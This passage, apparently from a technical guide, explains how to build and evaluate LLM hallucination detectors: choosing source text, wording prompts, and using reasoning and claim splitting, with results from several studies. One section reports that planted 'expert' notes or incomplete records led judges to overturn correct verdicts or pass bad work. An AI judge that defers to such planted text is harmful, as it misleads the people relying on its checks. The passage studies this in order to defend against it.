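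The wrong source raised recall by 15 points, although the predicted change was no more than three. The wrong source contains no information about which details of the answer are wrong, and it doesn't support most of the correct ones. The judge therefore flagged much more of the text, and some of what it flagged happened to be real errors. This is like lowering the threshold. The right source raised recall and also reduced false alarms, which a lower threshold can't do.

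A faulty search step that fetches the wrong documents could therefore look like an improvement in any test that counts only caught errors.

The recall figures are less certain than the false-alarm counts, because a small language model decided whether each complaint referred to a marked error. On a larger *RAGTruth* sample, this method gave a recall of 65% without the source and 91% with it. Counting any complaint that quoted the marked text gave 95% without the source and 92% with it. Without the source, the judge quoted so much of each answer that its quotes covered most errors without identifying them. The LLM-AggreFact results don't have this problem, because each claim has its own label.

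### How much of the source to show

Adding irrelevant documents to the right source lowered recall only slightly. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, recall fell from 92.3% to 90.3% with two irrelevant documents, 88.7% with five and 87.3% with ten. Documents on the same topic would probably lower recall more, since Verma's models often accepted a related case or a wrong page.

Smaller models can be much more sensitive to length and order. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with the evidence for each claim placed at eleven positions in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. Inputs ranged from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models were generally most accurate when the evidence came at the beginning or the end. On one dataset, Qwen2.5 7B judged 82% of claims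 correctly with the evidence alone and 62% with no evidence. With the evidence in the middle of the longest input, it judged only 52% correctly, which is worse than with no evidence. Qwen3 32B's accuracy with the evidence in the middle stayed between 76% and 83% at every length, compared with 64% with no evidence. These accuracy figures don't show whether the extra mistakes were misses or false alarms.

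Cutting the source to save space is riskier than leaving irrelevant text in, because the cut can remove the evidence. For this reason, the detector in *Fast and Faithful* (2026) reads everything the system retrieved. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a cut on judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses other software, such as the vehicle ID in a car-rental request. The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of each earlier search result. In one test, a result listed eight entries, and the correct one was either second, where the judges could see it, or last, where the cut removed it. The four judges' AUROC was 0.92 or higher when they could see the correct entry, and between 0.40 and 0.49 when they couldn't. In the second case, they tended to score a wrong value they could see above the correct one.

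A well-chosen selection can be short. In a test on 166 *RAGTruth* answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. Recall was 90.8%, compared with 92.7% for the full source, and false alarms per error-free answer rose from 3.36 to 3.73. (Both false-alarm counts are lower than in the wrong-source test, partly because this judge also had a list of what counts as an error.) When the judge got everything except those sentences, recall was still 87.0% but false alarms nearly tripled, so, as with the wrong source, measuring recall alone would have missed most of the damage.

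If the software picks sentences by searching for the exact detail in a claim, the detector may miss near-match errors, because that detail can appear in the source even when the claim uses it wrongly. Ma and colleagues tested 59 wrong values that appeared earlier in the agent's history. When they added a snippet around each appearance, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values. The largest judge, Qwen3.8 27B, accepted only two.

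Ma and colleagues' remedy is to have a separate model read the full history, without seeing the agent's value, and write down what the value should be and where it comes from. The judge then reads this note along with its usual shortened input. In the test with the hidden entry, the notes raised the AUROC of all four judges to at least 0.98. On three ordinary benchmarks, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 22 points. But the judges also follow wrong notes. When Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in the notes with a wrong one, AUROC on two of the benchmarks fell from at least 0.92 to between 0.43 and 0.78.

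A detector can also check each claim against pieces of the source of different sizes. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), splits the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and can check each claim against all 31. Short pieces make a single sentence stand out, and long ones keep evidence from different places together. But if support from one piece is enough to pass a claim, each extra piece gives a wrong claim another chance to pass.

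Once the text is chosen, numbering its sentences can reduce false alarms. Kumar and colleagues numbered them and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported. False alarms per error-free answer fell from 3.36 to 2.88, a smaller drop than they had predicted. The test had only 33 error-free answers, so the total fell from about 111 to about 95. Numbering didn't reduce misses (recall barely changed, from 92.7% to 92.2%), but it makes each flag easier for a person to check. It is also simpler than having the judge quote evidence in its reasoning.

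Rewriting the source seems a worse idea. When the judge restated long documents before checking their summaries, its balanced accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most of the restatements were accurate.

### Reference answers and status records

Many evaluation datasets include a reference answer that someone has already accepted as correct. On FRANK, giving the judge this answer as extra evidence undid much of the benefit of giving it the article.

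| Text given to the judge besides the summary | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% | 0.63 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% | 1.52 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 55.2% | 0.65 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% | 0.97 |

Giving the judge the reference summary along with the article raised recall by nine points but more than doubled false alarms. False alarms probably rose because two good summaries of an article can select different facts. The judge can then flag a correct sentence because the reference doesn't include it, even though the article supports it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but they didn't test this.

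The result reversed on HaluEval QA, where each question has one correct answer. A judge with the reference answer had a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 85.2% for a judge with the source text. Adding the reference to the source raised balanced accuracy by five points. Part of this advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, so the judge can easily accept it. Recall on the wrong answers is a fairer comparison, and it rose less, from 85.0% to 88.2%.

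A judge may also ignore a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told thirteen judges to grade answers strictly by the reference. In one version of the test, on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges did worst on answers that matched the altered reference, which they often rejected. Ma and colleagues found that judges do follow a wrong note, but their note concerned a vehicle ID, which a judge wouldn't have learned in training as it has learned science. A reference is therefore least dependable where a private document differs from common knowledge.

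Records about a document can also mislead a judge. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. They used 48 internet standards, each replaced by a newer one. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both versions, and in some runs a line from a record showing whether the older version was still in force. With a correct record, they caught nearly every outdated citation. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the entries, so that the record wrongly listed 24 of the replaced standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

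| Judge | Both texts, no record | Texts and incomplete record | Same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges had the same two texts in every column, but the incomplete record made them miss errors they could otherwise catch. Even a true statement led to misses, as Gemini caught only 6 of the 24 when the line read "no replacement recorded".

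The warning brought back false alarms as well as correct detections. Shah and colleagues included 48 older standards that newer ones had updated but not replaced, so citing them was still correct. Gemini flagged six of these when given only the texts, none when the incomplete record was added, and six again with the warning. Gemini seems to have gone back to ignoring the record rather than weighing it against the texts.

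A simple alternative is to keep the record out of the prompt. A program can look up the citation while the judge reads only the texts, and the system flags the answer if either finds a problem. Based on Shah and colleagues' counts, this would catch 47 of the 48 outdated citations with Gemini, compared with 25 when the incomplete record was in its prompt. It would also raise the same six false alarms on updated standards.

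### Copies of the same report

Retrieved passages often repeat one another, particularly in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They then tested whether judges treat copies as independent evidence, using claims about invented people so that the judges could not rely on prior knowledge. Each judge saw one or more short reports of a claim, each attributed to a different invented outlet, and decided whether the claim was true.

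| Judge | False claims accepted with one report | With three identical reports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% |

The increases for the two Gemini models could be due to chance. More copies didn't always increase acceptance, since phi4 accepted only 50% of the false claims with ten copies. The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the copies made the judges more likely to accept any claim without helping them tell true from false.

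Telling the judge that the reports were copies worked poorly. A note that all of them came from one wire story had little effect on Llama and phi4. With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report.

Removing the copies before the judge sees them worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles, then used software to group articles that seemed to copy one another and showed the judge one report per group. Each false claim appeared in a single article and ten rewrites of it. Phi4 accepted 67% of the false claims when it saw all the reports and 14% when it saw one per group, while its acceptance of true claims fell only from 51% to 49%. If a rejection counts as a flag, phi4's d′ rises from about −0.4 to 1.1; the first value is negative because phi4 accepted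 false claims more often than true ones. This gain depends partly on the setup, in which half the true claims had two or three independent sources and the false ones had only one. Llama's acceptance of true claims fell more than phi4's, by 10 points.

Software that compares wording caught none of the rewritten copies. Metales and colleagues also compared the names, numbers and quotations in each pair of reports, and treated the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these items were new. This method caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the cases where journalists had reworked the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. It also fails to detect when separate outlets have agreed to spread the same false claim.

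### Assembling the input for one claim

The ultrasound answer from *RAGTruth* shows how these choices fit together. It recommends 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures, but the source gives that range only for good pictures.

1. **Get the passages the system actually used.** Take them from its log. A new search might return different pages, and a wrong source would make the detector flag more without helping it find this error.
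2. **Check for cuts.** If a length limit ends the passage after the sentence about good pictures, the detector loses the one that settles the claim.
3. **Remove copies.** If two clinics publish the same paragraph, keep one. Keep both pages if each adds information of its own.
4. **Take out reference answers, earlier summaries and status labels.** A reference answer could stay in this case, because the source gives one range for the best pictures, but someone should first confirm that it matches the source.
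5. **Shorten the source only if it is too long for the detector.** Search with the question and not with the disputed detail. "When do 3D ultrasounds give the best pictures?" should find the range of 24 to 30 weeks, while a search for "20 to 32 weeks" could return only the sentence that seems to support the claim. Include the sentences before and after each match.
6. **Number the sentences and put them at the beginning or end of the prompt.** Require a sentence number for each contradiction the detector reports. An unsupported addition may have no sentence to cite, so let the detector report "no supporting sentence" instead.

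The evidence and the claim might then look like this:

> Sentence 14: For good pictures, have a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks.
>
> Sentence 15: The best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks.
>
> Claim: Have a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks for the best pictures.

The detector should flag the claim and cite sentence 15. Running it again with the range in the claim corrected to 24 to 30 weeks tests whether it is using the evidence. If it flags this version too, the first flag is weak evidence that it detected the error. A second test replaces the source with one for a different question. The new source supports neither version of the claim, so a detector that still passes the corrected one is relying on what it learned in training.

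## Wording the question put to the detector

The wording of the question affects which errors the detector reports, even when it has the right source. It may change how readily the detector flags text more than how well it tells errors from correct text, as system prompts did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, so false alarms matter as much as recall.

### A verdict or a list of errors

A prompt can ask whether a text contains any error or ask for a list of errors. A program can turn the list into a yes/no verdict by flagging every text with at least one listed error. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared the two approaches on FINAL, their benchmark of news summaries. Both prompts defined an error as anything the article doesn't support, and both had the model reason before answering. The list prompt missed fewer faulty summaries, but its precision was lower. The researchers suggest that models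 read more thoroughly when they have to find every error.

The list prompt also had a higher F1, but that doesn't prove it was better at telling summaries with errors from those without. About 80% of FINAL's summaries contain an error, so a detector that flagged every summary would have an F1 of 89%. On a test set like this, a detector can raise its F1 just by lowering its threshold for flagging a summary.

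Some systems ask the yes/no question first and request a list only for texts that fail it. The table gives averages for the four models on FINAL. The last column is calculated from each model's recall and precision, with repeated reports of the same error counted as wrong.

| Procedure | Recall | Precision | Wrong reports per 100 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 57% | 64% | 32 |
| Same model's yes/no verdict, then list | 42% | 76% | 13 |
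| Verdict from a model trained for the task, then list | 52% | 71% | 22 |
| Perfect verdict, then list | 57% | 72% | 22 |
| Perfect verdict, then list with a hint that errors exist | 58% | 67% | 29 |

A yes/no filter can't raise recall, because it only removes texts from the second step. When the models filtered the summaries themselves, they missed about a quarter of the errors they would otherwise have listed. They also made far fewer wrong reports, so the filter acted much like a higher threshold. It is best left out when misses are the main problem. If false alarms are the bigger problem, a separately trained filter is the better choice. It removed about ten wrong reports per 100 real errors and lowered recall by five points, while the models' own yes/no answers lowered it by 15.

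### Telling the detector that errors exist

The hint in the last row is a sentence at the start of the prompt stating that the summary is inconsistent with the text. The prompt also no longer offered "None" as an answer. Peisakhovsky and colleagues describe the result as higher recall but significantly lower precision. The drop in precision is clear, but average recall rose by only about one point, mostly because of GPT-4o. For every 100 real errors, GPT-4o caught four more and made about eight more wrong reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught no more and made about nine more wrong reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results didn't change.

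The researchers gave this hint only for summaries that contained errors. In ordinary use, most texts may have no errors, which would make the hint false and probably cause more false alarms than in the study.

Telling the model that a text contains errors can still be useful when people check every error it reports. While building FINAL, the researchers told GPT-4o that each summary was inconsistent and asked it to find as many errors as possible. Annotators then removed the false reports. This uncovered errors in 128 of the 500 summaries labelled consistent in the older dataset.

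### Naming the kinds of error

A prompt can also describe what the detector should look for without stating that it is there. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this on step-by-step moral judgments that GPT-4V had written about pictures. They made faulty versions by removing a necessary step, making one step contradict another, or adding a detail that wasn't in the picture or its caption.

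They then compared three prompts. The first, a general prompt, asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined all three kinds of error and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the judge to check for a missing step. The table gives the judge's recall, with d′ in brackets.

| Prompt | False-positive rate | Missing step | Contradiction | Invented detail |
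|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20% | 31% (0.35) | 75% (1.52) | 82% (1.76) |
| Definitions of all three kinds | 20% | 79% (1.65) | 98% (2.90) | 99% (3.17) |
| Extra instruction to check for missing steps | 50% | 90% (1.28) | 82% (0.92) | 80% (0.84) |

The definitions helped the judge tell flawed texts from sound ones for every kind of error. Recall on missing steps rose by 48 points, and the judge flagged no more of the sound texts than before.

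With the extra instruction, the judge caught another 11% of the missing steps, but it flagged half of the sound texts and caught fewer of the other errors. For invented details, the closest of the three to hallucinations, d′ fell below its value for the general question. Some of this drop may come from the judge mislabeling errors it noticed as missing steps. Even for missing steps, lowering the threshold would have worked better. With the definitions alone, a threshold low enough to flag half of the sound texts should catch about 95% of missing steps, compared with 90% with the extra instruction.

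Repeating the same question is no substitute for better wording. In another test, a judge read 50 texts with contradictions and 50 with missing steps, five times each. It caught every contradiction every time but failed to catch 58% of the missing steps even once.

The gains from the definitions are probably smaller in ordinary use. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and the same definitions to screen the sound texts and confirm the planted errors, so the test favours a prompt that contains those definitions. They also point out that people must suspect a kind of error before they can name it. One way to find out which kinds to name is to sort a detector's past misses by type. The prompt should cover all the kinds found, because a prompt that stresses the most common one could repeat what happened with missing steps.

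### Asking for support at the exact place cited

Verma wrote a stricter prompt after reading GPT-5's explanations for the wrong pages it had accepted. The original prompt asked whether the cited text supported the claim "explicitly or implicitly". The new one required three checks:

- If the paragraph quotes the case, the quoted words must appear on the cited page.
- The cited page itself must support the claim. Support elsewhere in the case doesn't count.
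- The page must support the specific claim, and being about the same area of law isn't enough.

The prompt also told the model not to write that a page "expressly states" something unless the page contained that statement or a close paraphrase. It included an example of a wrong page from the right case.

Recall on wrong pages rose for all fourteen model configurations, by 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions and 7 to 36 points on briefs. False-positive rates also rose, by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag any citation, correct or not, rather than more selective.

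The table shows the results of testing that conclusion with four models on court opinions. The last column gives the estimated recall if the prompt had lowered the threshold without changing d′.

| Model | False-positive rate | Recall | d′ | Recall expected from a lower threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1% → 5.1% | 36.5% → 51.5% | 1.39 → 1.67 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% → 22.7% | 38.4% → 66.2% | 0.92 → 1.17 | 57% |
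| GPT-5 | 11.6% → 16.9% | 55.5% → 68.8% | 1.33 → 1.45 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.9% → 36.4% | 59.2% → 77.9% | 1.41 → 1.12 | 86% |

For most models the prompt seems to have done both. On court opinions, d′ rose for twelve of the fourteen configurations, by 0.08 to 0.28, stayed about the same for Claude Sonnet 4, and fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On briefs, d′ rose for eleven, often by more, but that dataset has at most 145 citations with page numbers. Many of the gains on opinions are small enough that unequal spreads could account for them. Opus is the most convincing case because its recall rose by 15 points while its false-positive rate rose by only one.

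How many false alarms the new prompt adds depends heavily on the model. Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations to court cases, of which 50 give the wrong page. With the new prompt, Opus would catch 26 of the 50 errors instead of 18, and its false alarms would rise from 39 to 48. Flash would catch 39 instead of 30, but its false alarms would rise from 113 to 346. For each extra error caught, Opus would raise about one more false alarm and Flash about 25.

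Part of the gain may come from the check for quoted words, which ordinary text search could do with less computation. But that check can't explain all of the gain, because GPT-5's recall also rose by 10.5 points where the paragraph didn't quote the case, compared with 14 points where it did. The experiment can't separate the effect of the three checks from that of the added example, because Verma introduced them together.

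### Is it true, or does the source say it?

If the detector's job is to check support, the question in the prompt should be whether the source supports the statement. If the question is "Is this summary accurate?", a detector that passes "landed on Ryugu" in the Hayabusa2 summary has answered correctly, because the claim is true even though the source doesn't support it.

Asking the detector about support is necessary but not sufficient. Peisakhovsky and colleagues already did this in their prompts, and the models still missed many additions that were true but unsupported.

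The prompt could also present the source as one person's account, asking "According to the writer of this article, where did the craft land?" instead of "Where did the craft land?" This might make it clearer that the model should not judge by its own knowledge. Neither FINAL's prompts nor Verma's use this wording, so their results don't show whether it works. A fair test would use pairs of unsupported details, one true and one false, along with fully supported texts. If the wording works, recall on the true details should move closer to recall on the false ones, with no increase in false alarms on the supported texts.

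Strict wording about the source can also cause false alarms. Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted 100 wrong reports from each model by type. The two most common types flagged facts that a reader could deduce from the article and facts that the summary had left out. In the paper's illustration, one report flags the claim that Hayabusa2 is Japanese as unsupported, although the article mentions a Japanese spacecraft and then calls it Hayabusa2. Another report faults the summary for leaving out the praise for the mission. A less common type flagged word choice, such as "spacecraft" where the article has "probe".

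Telling the detector to ignore omissions may not be enough. The prompts asked only about facts in the summary, and the models reported omissions anyway. Requiring the detector to quote the exact words in the summary that are wrong might work better. An omission has no such words, so a program could discard any report whose quoted words don't appear in the summary.

### Notes about what someone else found

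Prompts in real systems often contain more than the question, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of an earlier automatic check. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how such notes affect judges that grade the work of AI agents. The judges could inspect the results themselves, for example by running code or querying a database.

The researchers recorded each judge's verdict, then added a one-sentence note saying that a "domain expert" had confidently reached the opposite one. The note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, then failed the work because of the expert's note. Deferring in this way was typical of the two Claude models. In 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's, the judge had reached the right conclusion before abandoning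 it.

In tests with Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting that a certain kind of error was present increased the number of kinds of error the judge reported far more than a note asking it to check for that error. The effect was also larger when the note used "definitely" rather than "might", and when it cited an expert rather than another language model. A note that named a reviewer but gave no finding had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. The tests did not measure whether the judge's reports were correct, but they suggest that a list of possible errors should be worded as things to check, never as things someone has found.

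Notes can also cause misses. When the expert's note was favorable, the judges passed some bad work that they had previously failed. This happened less often than the reverse on four of the five datasets, but a detector that reads "already checked, no problems found" could make the same mistake.

Brown and colleagues added a line telling Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The line reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5% of correct verdicts, but it also reduced helpful reversals from 30% to 12% of wrong verdicts. A judge that gets 80 of 100 cases right on its own would get about 72 right with the notes and about 78 with the notes and the warning, so removing the notes would still be better. This calculation depends on the experiment's design, in which the note always contradicted the judge. Notes from a reliable reviewer could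 be more helpful. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each part of its verdict reduced harmful reversals only to 16%.

### Warnings, and room for other answers

Warnings about other supplied information have a similar limit. In Shah and colleagues' test with internet standards, labelling the incomplete record an "unverified note from an automated tagger" had much the same effect as warning the judges that it was incomplete. With this label, GPT-5.5 caught all 24 affected citations, up from 9. But it also wrongly flagged 10 of 48 citations to older standards that were still in force, compared with none when it relied on the record and eight when it had no record. Like Gemini after the warning, GPT-5.5 seems to have ignored the record.

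Giving the judge another possible answer worked better for one model. Shah and colleagues added an option for reporting that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught only one of the 24 citations with the incomplete record, but with the new option it reported a conflict for 14 of them. It used the option on only one of the correct answers. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts but had no suitable way to report them. The other three judges rarely or never chose the option, so it is worth trying but may not help with a given model.

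Plainly asking a judge to check for the error may also help it tell errors from correct text. In a pilot, Shah and colleagues told four judges to first check whether a newer document had replaced the cited one. They scored each judge by the share of outdated citations it caught minus the share it wrongly flagged among citations that were current at the time in question. Compared with a prompt that only supplied the two documents, the instruction raised the score from 71 to 88 points for Claude Opus 4.5, from 92 to 100 for Gemini, from 67 to 75 for Gemma 4 26B and from −2 to 23 for Qwen 2.5 32B. The pilot used 24 pairs of documents for the first three judges, so the gains for Gemini and Gemma are only two pairs each.

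### Rewriting a weak prompt

The free-trial reply from Yu and colleagues can show how these findings apply. It makes five claims about a subscription offer, and the policy document supports only two of them. A weak prompt for checking it might be:

> A senior colleague has already found mistakes in this reply. Is the reply accurate? Answer yes or no.

The colleague's note happens to be true here, but the same prompt would also be used to check correct replies. The table lists the changes in the order someone could make them.

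| Change | New wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colleague's finding | None | In Brown and colleagues' tests, false notes overturned correct verdicts |
| Ask about support | "Does the policy document support every claim in the reply?" | A true claim can still be unsupported, though this wording alone won't catch them all |
| Ask for a list | "List every unsupported claim. If there are none, write 'none'." | On FINAL, yes/no questions let more faulty summaries through |
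| Name the kinds of error | "Check for claims that contradict the document, add to it or combine its facts wrongly." | Definitions raised recall without more false alarms in Park and colleagues' test |
| Ask for the exact support | "Find the sentences that support each claim. The same topic is not enough." | A similar instruction raised recall for every model Verma tested, usually with more false alarms |
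| Say what isn't an error | "Accept rewording and clear deductions. Ignore omissions." | These caused many of the wrong reports on FINAL |

The change from "yes or no" to a list also needs a rule for the final verdict. A program can flag the reply if the list contains at least one claim. Put together, with a required format for each report, the new prompt is:

> Compare the reply with the numbered sentences of the policy document. For each claim in the reply, find the sentences that support it. A sentence on the same topic is not enough, and a claim may need several sentences together to support it. Check for claims that contradict the document, add something it does not contain, or combine its facts wrongly. A claim counts as unsupported even if you believe it is true. Accept rewording and anything that clearly follows from the document. Ignore information that the reply leaves out. List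 every unsupported claim in the reply's exact words, with the number of any sentence that contradicts it. If no sentence mentions the point, write "not in the document". If every claim is supported, write "none".

The question allows for several sentences together supporting a claim because one of the two supported claims depends on three sentences. A detector that looked for a single matching sentence would probably flag that claim.

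The detector should list three errors in this reply: the two contradictions, about eligibility and identity verification, and the unsupported claim about priority email support. The tester should then correct the first two, delete the third and run the prompt again, when the correct answer is "none". If the detector still reports an error, undoing the prompt changes one at a time can show which instruction caused the false alarm. Before adopting the prompt, the tester should repeat both runs on a larger set of faulty and sound replies, because a single pair can't show how much the new wording improves recall or how many false alarms it adds.

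## Making the detector reason before its verdict

The rewritten prompt for the free-trial reply tells the detector to find support for each claim, but the detector can give a verdict without writing that work down. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so written reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Verma's prompt asked for the verdict first, so when a model's reasoning setting was off, the explanation it wrote afterwards couldn't improve its verdict.

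In free chain-of-thought reasoning, the detector works step by step without being given the steps. In claim splitting, it breaks the text into single claims and checks each one against the source. It can also quote the relevant part of the source before comparing it with the claim. One prompt can combine all three methods.

HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, splits each response into short statements and checks them one at a time, because an isolated error can be hard to notice when the text around it is correct.

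### Quote, compare, decide

Peisakhovsky and colleagues illustrate FINAL with a short text about Apollo 11. The source gives Neil Armstrong's age as 38 and Buzz Aldrin's as 39. It dates the launch to July 16, 1969 and puts the landing four days later. The summary makes both men 39 and has them taking part in the mission and landing on the Moon on July 16. A detector that quotes first could handle the two errors like this:

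| Step | Ages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Armstrong and Aldrin were both 39 | They landed on July 16, 1969 |
| Quote | "Neil Armstrong, 38, and Buzz Aldrin, 39" | "launched from the Kennedy Space Center on July 16, 1969"; "landed on the Moon four days later" |
| Compare | Aldrin's age matches, but Armstrong's doesn't | July 16 is the launch date, so the landing was on July 20 |
| Decide | Contradicted | Contradicted |

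The wrong date is the easier error to miss because "July 16, 1969" appears word for word in the source. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a wrong name or date can look supported when it shares keywords with a retrieved passage. The detector should therefore search the source for the landing rather than the date, and quote enough to show which event each date belongs to.

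A program can then check that every quotation appears in the source. This would catch invented quotations, like the sentences GPT-5 claimed to find on the wrong pages in Verma's test. It wouldn't catch a real quotation that supports something else, such as the launch sentence offered as proof of the landing date, so the detector still needs to compare each quotation with the claim.

Requiring quotations can also cause false alarms. If someone corrects the summary's date to July 20, the detector has to add four days to the launch date to check it, because the source never mentions July 20. A detector required to quote the exact date would flag the correct summary.

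When a detector reasons without quoting the source, it can repeat the text's error in its own description of the source. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case from *RAGTruth* in which an article wrongly says that a restaurant offers catering. The restaurant's record lists outdoor seating, free Wi-Fi and takeout, but no catering. A small model reasoned about the article in five steps. The first step was supposed to describe the record, but it included catering among the services. The later steps didn't check this against the record, and the model reported no hallucinations. If the prompt had required an exact quotation about catering from the record, the model would have had nothing to copy.

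### Free reasoning compared with claim splitting

Peisakhovsky and colleagues ran their four models from 2024 on FINAL in three ways: with a plain request for a list of errors, with the same request plus free reasoning, and with a pipeline that used separate steps to split the summary into claims, check each claim and merge duplicate reports. Each cell below gives recall, followed by the number of wrong reports per 100 real errors, calculated from recall and precision.

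| Model | No reasoning | Free reasoning | Claim splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35%, 15 | 51%, 24 | 52%, 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26%, 7 | 67%, 35 | 60%, 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49%, 58 | 54%, 33 | 30%, 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53%, 53 | 54%, 38 | 49%, 24 |
| Average | 41%, 33 | 57%, 32 | 48%, 25 |

On average, models caught 16 more of every 100 errors when they reasoned freely, with no increase in wrong reports, but no single model matched this average. Gemini and Llama reported too much without reasoning. With reasoning, they made far fewer wrong reports and caught as many errors or slightly more, so they clearly got better at telling errors from correct details.

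GPT-4o and Claude reported many more errors when they reasoned first. Claude caught 41 more errors per 100 and made 27 more wrong reports. Some of that gain probably came from flagging more readily, although most of the additional reports were right. The tradeoff between errors caught and wrong reports was still much better than GPT-4o's when the prompt stated that errors existed.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues conclude that letting a model reason freely works better than fixing its steps in advance. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because Gemini accounts for most of the gap. Without Gemini, free reasoning caught 57% of the errors and splitting caught 54%. Splitting also led to fewer wrong reports. For free reasoning, they chose the better of two prompt wordings for each model, but they took the splitting prompt unchanged from an older system, FActScore. This may have given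 free reasoning a small advantage.

### Errors that lie between claims

Splitting can remove an error before the detector has a chance to check it. A program might divide the Apollo 11 summary into these claims:

1. Armstrong was 39.
2. Aldrin was 39.
3. Armstrong and Aldrin took part in the Apollo 11 mission on July 16, 1969.
4. Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon.

The detector should flag the first claim. It can reasonably accept the third, because the mission launched that day, and the fourth, which is true. The wrong landing date is lost because none of the four claims links the date to the landing. If the fourth claim had kept the date, the detector could have caught the error.

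The same thing can happen with FINAL's wrong combinations, such as the misplaced "groundbreaking" in the Hayabusa2 summary. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests an extreme case with a benchmark called MontageLie, in which a language model rewrites accurate summaries of television episodes and books so that the individual claims stay correct but the overall story is wrong. Even a perfect detector would pass every rewritten text if it checked the claims one at a time.

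A model that splits text can also correct an error while rewording it. HallDetect guards against this by having the model copy each claim word for word, but copying doesn't guarantee that a date stays attached to the right event. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan et al., 2025) proposes separate measures for the two faults. Soundness is the share of listed claims that the original text makes, and completeness is whether the list covers everything in the text. The four Apollo claims are sound but incomplete. Someone building a detector that splits text can check a few dozen lists by hand for both faults before attributing missed errors to later steps.

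As a further safeguard, the detector can reread the whole text after checking the claims, looking only at how they connect: the order of events, causes, dates, and who did what. It needs the source for this step too.

Splitting also affects false alarms, because one rejected claim is usually enough to flag the whole text. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 3% of sound claims and makes these mistakes independently. It will flag 26% of sound texts with ten claims and 46% of those with twenty. The same detector therefore has a lower effective threshold for long texts than for short ones. To see this effect, the evaluator has to measure the false-positive rate for whole texts as well as for claims.

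Splitting a sentence into claims can also cause one error to be counted several times. Peisakhovsky and colleagues give the example of a summary sentence in which the government presents measures to stabilise prices, when in fact the central bank introduced them. Two of the three claims from that sentence contain the same mistake, so their pipeline needs a step that merges duplicates.

### Splitting and checking in one pass

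A detector can carry out every step in one prompt, without a separate program for each. Eliav and colleagues' prompt has the model split the text into claims, look for evidence and reach a verdict in a single piece of reasoning. For each claim, the model searches the source for a passage that supports or contradicts it. It then labels the claim supported, contradicted or, if it finds no such passage, neutral. The text passes only if every claim is supported.

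They compared this prompt with one that only asked whether the text was consistent with the source. Four of the models (QwQ 32B, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had special training in reasoning, so for them the test compared guided with unguided reasoning. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Models | Fact-checking claims | Answers to questions | Summaries | Average |
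|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary models | +4.9 | +3.2 | −2.3 | +1.9 |
| Four reasoning models | +5.2 | +1.4 | +4.7 | +3.8 |

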